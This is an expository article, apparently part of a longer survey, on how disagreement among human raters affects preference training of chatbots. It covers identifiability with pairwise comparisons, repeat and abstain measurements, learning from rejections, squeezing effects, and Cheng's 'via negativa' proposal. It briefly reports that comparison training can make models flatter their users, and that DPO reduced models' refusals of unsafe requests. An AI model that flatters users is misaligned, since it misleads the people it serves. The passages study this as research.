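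Nobody has directly measured how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between raters, but the figures above allow a rough estimate. Raters had significant preferences for opposite responses in 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. Suppose these preferences are as stable as the "much better" verdicts in the three-day retest, 74% of which stayed on the same side. If two opposed raters change their minds independently, both would keep their positions about 55% of the time. Strong, lasting conflict would then remain on roughly 6% to 8% of all pairs, or about 15% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and a third of those in HelpSteer2.

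The true figure could be well above or below this. The retest involved only 46 such verdicts from ten people. Raters may waver more on the pairs that divide them, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, because small panels often miss minority views. If 10% of users strongly prefer one answer, about two-thirds of four-person panels will include none of them.

Raters are most likely to have lasting disagreements about length and format, creative writing, ambiguous requests and refusals. They are less likely to have them about greetings, where many raters may have no real preference, or about matters of fact.

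A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by asking what an ambiguous request means, or by giving a short answer and offering more detail. It is harder to satisfy both people when one thinks the chatbot should help with a request and the other thinks it should refuse everyone. Disagreements over refusal made up only 4% to 5% of the divided pairs that Zhang and colleagues labelled. But when they used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test set drawn from real conversations, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing.

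## Can pairwise comparisons tell a divided population from an undecided one?

Anonymous pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a divided population from an undecided one. An even split may come from two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or from raters who barely care and click more or less at random. This is why the previous section's estimate of lasting conflict needed a figure from a separate retest, which more comparisons of the same kind could not have replaced.

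### Two populations with the same comparisons

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a poem and asks for its opinion. Answer A only praises the poem, B praises it and suggests one change, and C criticizes it bluntly. In one population, half the raters want encouragement and rank A over B over C, while the other half want criticism and rank C over B over A. B is the natural compromise because it is everyone's second choice.

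In another population, half the raters rank B over A over C. The other half dislike compliments followed by a "but", and rank C over A over B. Now A is everyone's second choice, and half the raters like B least.

Every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations. Half the raters prefer A to B and half prefer B to A, although the half that prefers A in one population prefers B in the other. C is the favourite of one half and the last choice of the other in both populations, so it ties with A and with B. An undecided population, in which raters see no difference between the answers and pick at random, would produce the same three even splits.

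| Question | B is the compromise | A is the compromise | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| B or C? | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| A or C? | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Which of A, B and C is best? | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| Which of A, B and C is worst? | 50 / 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 / 50 | 33 / 33 / 33 |

Asking raters for the best of the three answers separates all three populations, and so does asking for the worst. Their choices of the best answer alone don't show that B is a compromise, since B would also get no votes if everyone ranked it last. A developer who also asks for the worst answer can rule that out.

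*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) shows how to build such pairs of populations for any number of options. With three options, the construction gives the two divided populations above. With four, even complete rankings of every set of three may not be enough to tell two populations apart. One pair of populations would give identical answers to all such questions, although a quarter of the voters put A first in one population and nobody does in the other.

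They prove that no procedure can reliably find the option with the most first choices if every question it asks leaves out at least one option. In the worst case, such a procedure does no better than picking an option at random. A developer can, however, calculate Borda scores from pairwise comparisons alone.

No rater could rank every answer a chatbot might write, so to learn how tastes are distributed, a developer has to assume something about how a rater's opinion of one answer relates to their opinion of another.

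### A perfect fit is no sign of agreement

An earlier section showed that a Bradley–Terry model exactly fits the comparisons from the divided population that judged S, R and L, the three answers about running with a cold. So a reward model can fit well even when raters' tastes differ, although it gives each answer a single score, as if all raters had the same taste.

On average, 100 raters with no camps among them could produce the same splits. They would do so if each found R slightly better than S or L, picked it 70% of the time against either, and chose between S and L at random. The reward model would again have an average loss of 0.61 on comparisons that involve R and 0.69 on comparisons of S with L. No other reward model could achieve a lower loss on either population. The developer would see a perfect fit in both cases, although in the divided population 60 people want R changed, 30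 in one direction and 30 in the other.

Many divided populations do fit a single Bradley–Terry model badly. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that one such model cannot in general describe a mixture of raters who each follow a different Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose 70 raters rank the answers about the poem A over B over C, and 30 rank them C over B over A. All three comparisons then split 70 to 30. A Bradley–Terry model that fits A against B and B against C adds the two reward gaps, so it predicts that 84% of raters prefer A to C, when only 70% do.

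A bad fit doesn't prove that the raters are divided either. If all 100 raters ranked A over B over C but picked the lower-ranked output 30% of the time, however far apart the two outputs were in quality, every comparison would again split 70 to 30. The Bradley–Terry model would fit badly because it assumes that raters make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

### Opposite tastes cancel out

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that pairwise comparisons can completely hide a division among raters. The proof considers an unlimited number of raters who each make one comparison. Each answer y has a list of numerical features f(y), such as length and formality, and each rater has a list of weights for those features, called a taste vector w. The rater's reward for an answer is the weighted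 sum w · f(y).

Suppose half the raters have taste vector w and the other half have −w, so that whatever one half likes, the other dislikes equally strongly. For any two answers y and z, let d be the reward gap w · f(y) − w · f(z) for the first half. The gap for the other half is −d. If each rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, then

P(y over z) = ½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

where σ is the logistic function. The two terms add up to one half because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). If d is 3, for instance, 95% of one half prefer y and 5% of the other half do, which averages to 50%.

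The result does not depend on the taste vector. Raters who are strongly divided over length would produce the same data as raters who are divided over formality, or raters who care about none of the features and so have zero weights. The distribution of tastes is not identifiable, so even unlimited data of this kind could not recover it.

The camps don't have to be equal for this to matter. Suppose 70 of 100 raters have taste w and 30 have −w. Then

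P(y over z) = 0.7 σ(d) + 0.3 (1 − σ(d)) = 0.4 σ(d) + 0.3

A population in which 40 raters have taste w and 60 have no preference gives exactly the same result as one in which 70 have taste w and 30 have the opposite taste. The 60 undecided raters contribute 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 to either output's share of the votes, and so do the 30 dissenters combined with the 30 members of the majority they cancel out. A developer couldn't tell from the comparisons whether 30 raters have the opposite taste or none do.

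Choosing better comparisons doesn't solve the problem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that when feedback is anonymous, training can reach at most one setting of the reward model's identifiable parameters, whichever comparisons the developer chooses. A developer who can weight individual raters' verdicts differently can reach any weighted average of the raters' preferences.

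### What a third option adds

Opposite tastes no longer cancel when raters choose among three answers. The usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model makes the chance of choosing an answer proportional to exp(r(y)). Suppose three answers differ only in length, with a feature value of −1 for short, 0 for medium and 1 for long. Half the raters have a taste of 3 and half have −3.

The half of raters who like length choose the long answer 95% of the time and the medium one 5% of the time, and almost never choose the short one. The other half do the reverse. Together, they choose the long and short answers about 48% of the time each and the medium one about 5% of the time. Undecided raters would choose each answer a third of the time. The medium answer's low share therefore shows that the raters are divided, even though every pairwise comparison is a tie.

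Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which extends this to any distribution of tastes. Given an unlimited number of raters who each choose a favourite from at least three options, the whole distribution is identifiable. Raters don't have to rank the options they didn't choose. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

- Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their choices follow the formula above.
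- The features of the options vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- Raters' tastes are unrelated to the prompts and answers they see.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough for the distribution's averages, variances and higher moments to determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

This is consistent with the impossibility result for four options, because that result allows any mixture of rankings. With linear rewards, a rater's opinion of one answer is related to their opinion of every other answer with similar features, so choices from many different trios can provide information that any one trio lacks.

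The assumptions are hard to meet with language models. A reward model usually learns its features from the data instead of starting with a known list. If a developer samples three answers from the same model, all three may be long and polite, and the developer will learn little about raters' tastes for length or politeness from the choice among them. The independence assumption is reasonable for paid annotators who receive prompts at random. It is less plausible for users who write their own prompts, since people who like brief answers may also ask different questions. Chidambaram and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards as an open problem.

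They also ran a simulation with three invented personalities, two of which had exactly opposite tastes. Each simulated rater chose just once, from two or three short phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The researchers then used the choices to sort raters into groups and train a separate model for each group.

With choices between two phrases, the best-matching models correctly predicted the opposed personalities' preferences 52% and 55% of the time. With three phrases, both figures were 58%, while accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models given the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%. The third option helped where the theory predicts it should. The method could in principle recover the groups from unlimited data, but it was still far from doing so with the data it had.

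### Linking one rater's verdicts

A developer who knows which verdicts came from the same person can learn more without offering a third option. Suppose each rater of the poem compares A with B, and then B with C. When B is the compromise, half the raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the other half have the opposite preferences. When A is the compromise, half the raters choose B both times and the other half never choose it. Undecided raters spread evenly over all four combinations. Each comparison splits 50 to 50 in all three cases, so the developer can distinguish the populations only by looking at each rater's two verdicts together.

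With enough comparisons, a developer could recover one rater's entire taste vector. If p is the rater's chance of preferring y to z, then linear rewards imply that

log(p / (1 − p)) = w · (f(y) − f(z))

Each comparison gives one equation for the weights, so a model with 4,000 features needs at least 4,000 sufficiently different comparisons from the same person. Each equation also requires the value of p, which a single verdict doesn't provide. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this burden grows as reward models become more complex.

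Shirali and colleagues have the more modest goal of estimating how much the reward gap between two answers varies from rater to rater. They prove that a broad class of statistical methods, including most in practical use, cannot estimate this variance reliably from anonymous comparisons, but two linked verdicts per rater are enough.

One way to tell a divided population from an undecided one is to collect two verdicts from each rater, possibly on different prompts, and train a model to predict how likely a rater is to give both. The developer then uses the model to predict verdicts when the same comparison appears twice. If a rater who prefers response y once is more likely than the average rater to prefer it again, raters must differ in how they lean. This method only approximates the variance in raters' preferences, and it relies on the model generalising to repeated comparisons, which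 may be absent from its training data.

Developers who can't tell which verdicts came from the same rater might be able to use response times instead. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) treats a rater's response time as a sign of how strongly they feel, and estimates the population's average preference from anonymous choices and response times. By this reasoning, a population divided into two determined camps should answer faster than an undecided one, even if the choices split evenly in both populations.

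### Three quantities behind one percentage

The examples so far have mixed two kinds of undecided rater. One prefers y on some days and z on others. The other never has a preference and chooses only because the interface requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* separates these cases without assuming linear rewards or a Bradley–Terry model.

Take one pair of answers, y and z. On any given occasion, a rater might prefer y, prefer z, or give neither as their honest response. Call the rater's chance of preferring y minus their chance of preferring z their lean. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers z to 1 for someone who always prefers y. Three quantities then describe the population:

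- Average direction is the mean of all the raters' leans.
- Persistent disagreement is the variance of those leans. It is 0 when everyone leans the same way to the same degree, and 1 when half the raters always prefer y and half always prefer z.
- Non-binary mass is the average chance that a rater's honest response is neither, for example because they see a tie or can't compare the answers.

Suppose the interface forces a choice, and raters with no preference flip a fair coin. The coin adds equally to both sides, so it doesn't change the difference between a rater's chances of choosing y and z. A rater's chance of choosing y is therefore (1 + lean)/2, and across the population

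share choosing y = (1 + average direction) / 2

The formula doesn't include the other two quantities, so a 70 to 30 split fixes the average direction at 0.4 but leaves persistent disagreement anywhere from 0 to 0.84 and non-binary mass anywhere from 0 to 0.6. Persistent disagreement is 0.84 if 70 raters always prefer y and 30 always prefer z. Non-binary mass is 0.6 if 40 raters prefer y and the other 60 have no preference.

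No statistical test can separate such populations, because they produce the same data. For any two of them, a test based only on anonymous forced choices will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them, however many choices the developer collects.

Raters with no preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin would. Suppose 60 raters split evenly between two answers and 40 have no preference, but all 40 click the answer on the left because they read it first. That answer wins by 70 to 30, although raters with a preference are evenly split. Showing the answers in random order would remove this bias, but it wouldn't help if raters with no preference tended to click the longer answer. If developers don't know how these raters choose, they can't tell from forced choices even which answer is preferred on average.

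### Asking the same rater again

Repeating a comparison with the same rater reveals persistent disagreement. To see why, record each choice of y as 1 and each choice of z as −1, and multiply two verdicts together. The product is 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, so

chance of disagreement = (1 − average product) / 2

For two different raters picked at random, the verdicts are independent, and the average product is the average direction squared. For two verdicts from one rater, the average product is that rater's lean squared. Averaged over all raters, the squared lean equals the average direction squared plus the variance of the leans, which is the persistent disagreement. Subtracting one chance of disagreement from the other gives

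different-rater disagreement − same-rater disagreement = persistent disagreement / 2

In the population that judged S, R and L, 70 raters always prefer R to S and 30 always prefer S. Two different raters disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and no rater ever disagrees with themselves. The gap between these rates is 0.42, so persistent disagreement is 0.84. If instead every rater preferred R 70% of the time, raters would disagree with themselves as often as with each other, 42% of the time, and the gap would be zero.

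Most real cases probably lie in between. If half the raters choose y 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, two different raters disagree in 50% of cases, and the same rater asked twice gives different answers in 18%. The persistent disagreement is then 0.64.

The formula also gives an upper limit on persistent disagreement when only retest data exist. In the three-day retest described in the previous section, raters reversed themselves in 32% of comparisons. Two randomly chosen raters should disagree at most half the time on a forced choice between two answers, so the gap between their disagreement rate and the reversal rate could be at most 18 percentage points, and persistent disagreement at most 0.36. This limit is rough because the retest was small.

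The result assumes that a rater's second verdict doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers their earlier choice may repeat it to appear consistent, which makes a passing preference look lasting. A long delay reduces this risk but gives the rater's standards more time to change, which makes lasting disagreement look smaller. Raters may also disagree consistently because they interpret the instructions differently, and repeating the question won't reveal that.

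### Letting raters abstain

Repeating a comparison doesn't distinguish a torn rater from one with no preference, because if both are equally likely to choose either answer, both will contradict themselves half the time. Letting raters abstain does distinguish them, because a torn rater still picks an answer while a rater with no preference can decline. The share of abstentions is the non-binary mass, and the share choosing y minus the share choosing z is the average direction.

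Abstentions alone don't reveal persistent disagreement. Two equal-sized camps with fixed preferences and a population of undecided raters would both split evenly and never abstain. To recover all three quantities, a developer needs to repeat comparisons with the same raters as well as offer an abstain option.

| What the developer measures | All raters torn | Two fixed camps | No rater has a preference |
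|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, y against z | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Same rater changes sides on a repeat | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Raters who abstain when allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This assumes that raters use the button honestly. Some may abstain to save effort despite a mild preference, while others may feel obliged to pick a winner. A single abstain button also groups together raters who consider both answers excellent, those who consider both useless, and those who can't weigh one answer's accuracy against the other's kindness. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that one button for ties and incomparable answers reveals only their total, while separate buttons reveal how common each is. The same reasoning supports Chatbot Arena's separate buttons for ties and both-bad votes.

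Repeating a comparison with the abstain option available also shows whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether people who often abstain tend to favor one answer when they do choose.

### A test on synthetic data

The researchers checked these results in a simulation, with no human raters and no reward model. They generated 360 comparisons, 120 of each of three kinds, and asked whether a simple rule could choose the right response to each:

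- Where persistent disagreement and non-binary mass were both low (0.02), the right response was to average out the noise.
- Where persistent disagreement was high (0.35), it was to personalise the answer.
- Where non-binary mass was high (0.35), it was to ask for more information.

All three kinds had the same set of average directions, so they could not be told apart from forced choices alone. The researchers started with 512 anonymous forced choices per comparison, then added between 2 and 64 pairs of repeated verdicts and the same number of verdicts with an abstain option. The repeats identified the cases that called for personalisation but not those that called for more information, and the abstain option did the reverse. Identifying all three kinds required both.

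The rule that used forced choices alone was right a third of the time only because the researchers had set it to average out the noise in every case, so its score illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it. The simulated raters also behaved exactly as the theory assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people who remember their answers or misuse the abstain button.

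Even under these conditions, the method needs many repeats. With 64 pairs, the estimate of persistent disagreement has a standard error of about 0.12, and the low-disagreement cases were only 0.13 below the threshold for personalising, so about one in seven pure-noise cases would be mistaken for persistent disagreement. MultiPref's four verdicts on each pair all come from different raters, so a developer working at that scale would have to add repeats and pool them across many similar pairs.

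## What does a model learn from rejections alone?

A model trained only on rejections learns to write the rejected outputs less often, and its existing tendencies largely determine what it writes instead. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so lowering one must raise others, but a rejection alone doesn't specify which. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) includes among its baselines both unlikelihood training, which only lowers the probability of the original answer, and supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of a named alternative.

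### When raters see only one answer

In the earlier question about running with a cold, 30 raters want the short answer S, 30 want the long answer L, and 40 prefer the current answer R. Suppose the base model writes R 60% of the time, S 30% and L 10%. The developer shows raters only R, receives 60 rejections, and penalises R until the model writes it 20% of the time.

The closed form from the first section multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r(y)/lambda) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Nobody has judged S or L, so their rewards stay at zero. With lambda at 1, a reward of −1.79 for R has the required effect, because exp(−1.79) is about 1/6:

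- R: 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, which becomes 0.2 after rescaling
- S: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which becomes 0.6
- L: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which becomes 0.2

S gains 30 percentage points and L gains 10, although the same number of raters wanted each. S was three times as likely as L before training and still is, because the data contains no information about how to choose between them. If the base model had favoured L instead, the same 60 rejections would have produced mostly long answers.

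Training has also made the chatbot less popular. If raters reject everything except their favourite, 60% of them reject R and 70% reject each of the other two answers. The expected rejection rate was 64% before training (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70) and is 68% afterwards (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 70).

### When raters see the others too

A developer who keeps collecting feedback would notice this. The retrained model often writes S, raters reject S even more often than they rejected R, and the next round of training makes S less common. Suppose all 100 raters judge all three answers, and each answer's reward is minus the share of raters who reject it. R's reward is then −0.6, and S and L each have −0.7. With lambda at 0.1, R's small advantage is enough to make it more common than it was at the start.

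| Situation | R | S | L | Expected rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| Raters judge only R | 20% | 60% | 20% | 68% |
| Raters judge all three | 80% | 15% | 5% | 62% |

So rejections alone can lead the model back to the answer that beats both others in a majority vote. But they can't change the ratio between S and L, which stays at three to one because raters reject both at the same rate. As an earlier section showed, the tallies would be identical if both camps had ranked R last. The model would then write R 80% of the time, although 60 raters liked it less than either alternative.

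The recovery also depends on raters seeing every answer that matters. When all the verdicts are negative, an unjudged answer looks better than any judged one. Suppose the base model also writes a fourth answer once in a thousand times, and raters never see it. If its reward stays at zero, the same training raises its probability to about 35%. A reward model would usually score it close to similar answers, which would make the increase smaller. Developers can also shift the rewards to average zero, or sample new answers after each round so that raters can reject any that have become common.

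### How to penalise answers without ruining the model

Training that only lowers the probability of rejected answers can make a model useless. The logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the training has no natural stopping point, and it can damage abilities unrelated to the rejected answers. Methods that learn from rejections therefore need something that limits how much the model changes.

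Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, use the model's own answers for this purpose. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, takes an answer that people have rejected and compares it with several answers that the model has written itself. With the settings from their experiments, the loss is

loss = −log σ(average r(own answers) − r(rejected answer))

Here σ is the logistic function and r(y) is lambda × log(trained(y)/base(y)), the same reward as in DPO. The loss falls when the rejected answer becomes less likely relative to the model's own answers. Those answers anchor the model, because it has to keep giving them a reasonable probability.

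The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety dataset, each paired with one answer that humans had rejected. A separate reward model then scored how harmful its answers were, where lower is better. Alpaca's score fell from 1.36 to −4.27 after training. DPO reached only −3.16 with about 23 times as many human labels, and a method that only lowered the probability of rejected answers reached 1.21. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original's in 62% of comparisons. However, the model's helpfulness score dropped from −11.86 to −13.17.

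But besides the rejections, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, including moral ones, when it wrote the answers that served as anchors. Without those instructions, harmfulness fell only to 1.09, so most of the improvement depended on the researchers telling the model what kind of answer to give instead.

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, rely on a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Their method, PMPO, can learn from accepted answers, rejected answers or a mixture. The version that uses only rejected answers maximises

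−(average of log trained(y) over rejected answers) − lambda × (divergence from the base model)

This divergence is measured in the opposite direction from the one in the first section. It is large when the trained model rarely writes something the base model often writes.

The three answers about running show why the penalty has to be strong. Under this objective, the best probability for each answer is proportional to

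lambda × base(y) − share of all rejections that fall on y

If raters see and reject only R, its share of the rejections is 1 and the shares of S and L are 0. With lambda at 2, the value the researchers normally used for reject-only training, the formula gives 0.2 for R, 0.6 for S and 0.2 for L, the same probabilities as in the earlier calculation. If lambda is below about 1.67, the formula gives R a negative probability and the objective has no best solution, because it keeps improving as R's probability approaches zero. Consistent with this, reject-only training on simulated control tasks worked well only with lambda above 1, and leaving out the penalty could quickly make the model collapse.

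Negative examples can be very useful with a strong enough penalty. In a robot-stacking task, Abdolmaleki and colleagues had a program imitate 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad, and it earned an average reward of 24. Extra training on the good examples raised this to 26, training against the bad ones raised it to 77, and doing both raised it to 93. A learned scoring function labelled the examples as good or bad, so the labels involved no disagreement between human raters.

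The researchers also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model ranked four answers, and the bottom two counted as rejected. Training on these rejections alone raised the reward, though training on both halves of the ranking raised it faster. This test provides little evidence about learning from thumbs-down data, because the "rejections" came from comparing answers with one another.

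### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down together

*KTO*, which the first section mentioned as a method for good-or-bad labels, takes its approach from prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Training maximises the average value of the labelled answers:

value of a good answer = σ(r(y) − r0)

value of a bad answer = σ(r0 − r(y))

The reward r(y) has the same definition as in DPO, and r0 is a reference point based on how far the model as a whole has drifted from the base model. The logistic curve flattens at both ends, so once a bad answer has become very unlikely, it has almost no further effect on training. When the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 52.6 to 6.1. Removing the reference point instead lowered the score to 49.0.

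The same model scored 53.5 on grade-school mathematics problems after KTO training and 40.0 after DPO. In another experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples, leaving ten bad ones for every good one, and KTO still outperformed DPO. This doesn't show that a model can learn mostly from rejections, because they gave each remaining good example more than 13 times the weight of a bad one. In total, the good examples still counted for about a third more than the bad ones.

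KTO also handles disagreement among raters differently from DPO. Suppose 70 raters prefer answer y to answer z and 30 prefer z, but the base model writes z 80% of the time. With lambda at 1, DPO's best solution still writes z about 63% of the time, because the preference for y is too weak to offset the base model's tendency to write z. *KTO* proves that its update always makes the majority's choice more likely relative to the other, provided that good and bad labels have equal weight.

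This protects the majority from an unsuitable base model, but it doesn't help the minority. When 70 raters approve of an answer and 30 reject it, the rejections cancel 30 of the approvals, just as opposing judgments cancel each other in anonymous comparisons.

### Why rejection works for mathematics

The most impressive results from negative feedback come from problems with checkable answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a model on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem and a program checked them. One version of the training only raised the probability of correct answers. Another only lowered the probability of wrong ones, by minimising

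total probability of wrong answers

The table shows how Qwen2.5-Math-7B then performed on unseen problems from the same benchmark. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that uses both kinds of answer.

| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% |

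The model trained only on its mistakes did almost as well on the first attempt as the one trained on both its mistakes and its correct answers. It also kept more variety in its answers, which helps when a model can try many times. Training on correct answers alone made the model repeat solutions it had already found.

Zhu and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the base model and found that this improved the results. They attribute the stability of training to two features of the updates. The model produces the wrong answers itself, so once it stops making a mistake, there is nothing left to penalise. The updates are also small for words that the model is almost certain about, which protects basic grammar and vocabulary even when they appear in a wrong answer. Performance still declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps. Adding the correct answers back at a tenth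 of the weight prevented the decline and raised the first-attempt score to 76.6%.

The untrained model could already solve 96.9% of the problems with enough attempts, so the right answer was usually among the alternatives that gained probability when a wrong one lost it. If another wrong answer gained probability, the program rejected that too. This can continue until mostly correct answers remain, because a correct answer always passes the check. In the running example, every answer fails with at least 60 of the 100 raters, so the process can't settle on an answer in the same way.

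### Likely answers gain the most

In the closed form, S and L keep their three-to-one ratio. Actual training moves in small steps and, without a penalty to restrain it, can make the ratio more uneven. A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues show that when training lowers the probability of one option, the scores of the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the option that is already most likely among them gets the largest boost.

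If training adjusts the scores of R, S and L directly, S has reached 68% and L only 12% by the time R has fallen to 20%. If training continues until R is at 1%, S reaches 95% and L falls to 4%, less than half its original share. By rejecting R, the 30 raters who wanted a longer answer would have helped to make long answers rarer.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove for a simple classifier that most of the lost probability moves to whichever option was already the most likely, and that the effect is stronger when the rejected option was already unlikely. Unlikely rejected answers are common when developers train on an existing dataset, because their own model might never have produced those answers.

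The researchers then used DPO to train several small language models on 5,000 comparisons and tracked how likely the models were to give various answers. The preferred answers, the rejected ones and rewordings of both all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, the researchers looked at the sequence formed by the model's most likely word at each point. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63, faster than that of the preferred answers rose when they trained a model to imitate those answers. The most likely words don't necessarily make a good answer, and the researchers suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why some models begin to repeat themselves.

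*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing grows stronger late in training, when the rejected answers have already become unlikely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore weakens the push against a rejected answer once its probability is very low. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead limits the growth of training updates in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, which it identifies as the source of the problem. Ren and Sutherland first train the model to imitate both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model beat one trained in the usual way 69% of the time with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% of the time with Claude.

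These remedies stop the model from concentrating on a few outputs. They don't provide the missing information about what the raters wanted.

### When naming an alternative isn't enough

Even when raters pick the better of two answers, training can shift probability to an unintended one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study cases in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training, which they call likelihood displacement. DPO only has to widen the gap between the two answers, so it can succeed while both lose probability to a third.

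In one experiment, small models were trained to answer a single question with "No" rather than "Never". In one of the models, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the proposed explanation is that training favours words whose lists resemble the difference between those for "No" and "Never". What the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, largely cancels out of that difference, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

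The same thing happened in an experiment meant to make models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, a model wrote two answers. A refusal counted as better than an answer that complied, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training penalised a good refusal for being slightly worse than another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts.

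The researchers solved the problem by discarding the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the clearest differences, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Pairs in which both answers complied had caused the same damage as pairs in which both refused. A record of whether both answers or neither was acceptable would have helped the researchers identify such pairs before training.

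Rejected answers can be useful even when they closely resemble good ones. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret showing that models learn much more from wrong answers that are nearly right than from random wrong ones. A near miss in a reasoning problem contains a definite error, and correcting it leads towards the right answer. But two equally firm refusals may differ only in wording, in which case penalising one teaches the model nothing useful about safety.

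### The case for learning what people reject

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026) draws a much more optimistic conclusion from the success of negative feedback, arguing that developers should concentrate on learning what people reject instead of what they prefer. The paper offers a theory of why methods such as those of Zhu and colleagues and Duan and colleagues work, but presents no new experiments.

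Cheng argues that when a developer asks which answer is better, raters have to weigh accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities at once. The ideal level of each depends on the others and on who is asking, so no finite set of comparisons can describe the whole preference. Raters may also fall back on something easier to judge, such as whether an answer agrees with them. Cheng thinks this is why training on comparisons tends to produce models that flatter their users.

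The question "What is wrong with this answer?" has simpler replies. An answer might name the wrong capital of Germany, contradict itself or reveal private information. Cheng describes prohibitions on such faults as discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable across contexts. They also accumulate, because each new prohibition rules out some answers and never readmits any that were already excluded. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, almost anything the model could still say would be acceptable, and its general competence would handle what the prohibitions don't cover.

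Karl Popper's philosophy of science provides the model for this asymmetry. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. Similarly, one clear error rules out an answer, but one favourable comparison doesn't show that it is the best possible.

The experiments support part of this theory. Zhu and colleagues' results fit it well, since a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is wrong whoever reads it. Duan and colleagues' method fits less well because it needed instructions about what to write instead. KTO gives losses and gains equal weight by default, although Cheng also reads it as evidence that losses deserve more. *KTO* recommends that good examples count for at least as much as bad ones in total, though it suggests the reverse may work better for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

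### Can prohibitions conflict?

Cheng calls prohibitions "cumulative and non-conflicting" because a new one never allows an answer that an earlier one ruled out. This is true, but the set of permitted answers will shrink as prohibitions accumulate, and eventually there may be none left.

Preferences can remain incompatible when raters state them as prohibitions. Suppose the raters who want S forbid any answer to the question about running that is longer than ten words, and those who want L forbid any answer without a full list of exceptions. Both rules are discrete and stable, and anyone can check them. Together they exclude every answer the chatbot could give, including S, R and L, because a full list of exceptions doesn't fit into ten words.

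Cheng could reply that "too long" isn't a prohibition in the intended sense, because the right length depends on the question and the reader, so a rule about length is neither independent nor stable. That would save the theory but narrow it to exclude many of the rejections developers receive, since length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found between raters.

The premise does hold for factual errors. If one rater rejects an answer because it gives the wrong dose and another because it cites a study that doesn't exist, a corrected answer can satisfy both. It also holds for harms that everyone recognises, such as instructions for making a weapon, because removing them doesn't conflict with any other rater's complaint.

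Cheng's example of good practice is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. These principles can be consistent because a single organisation writes them and can remove contradictions before training begins. In Coyne's terms, Constitutional AI extends the designers' judgment to new cases, while thumbs-down verdicts from thousands of users may combine the judgments of people who disagree.

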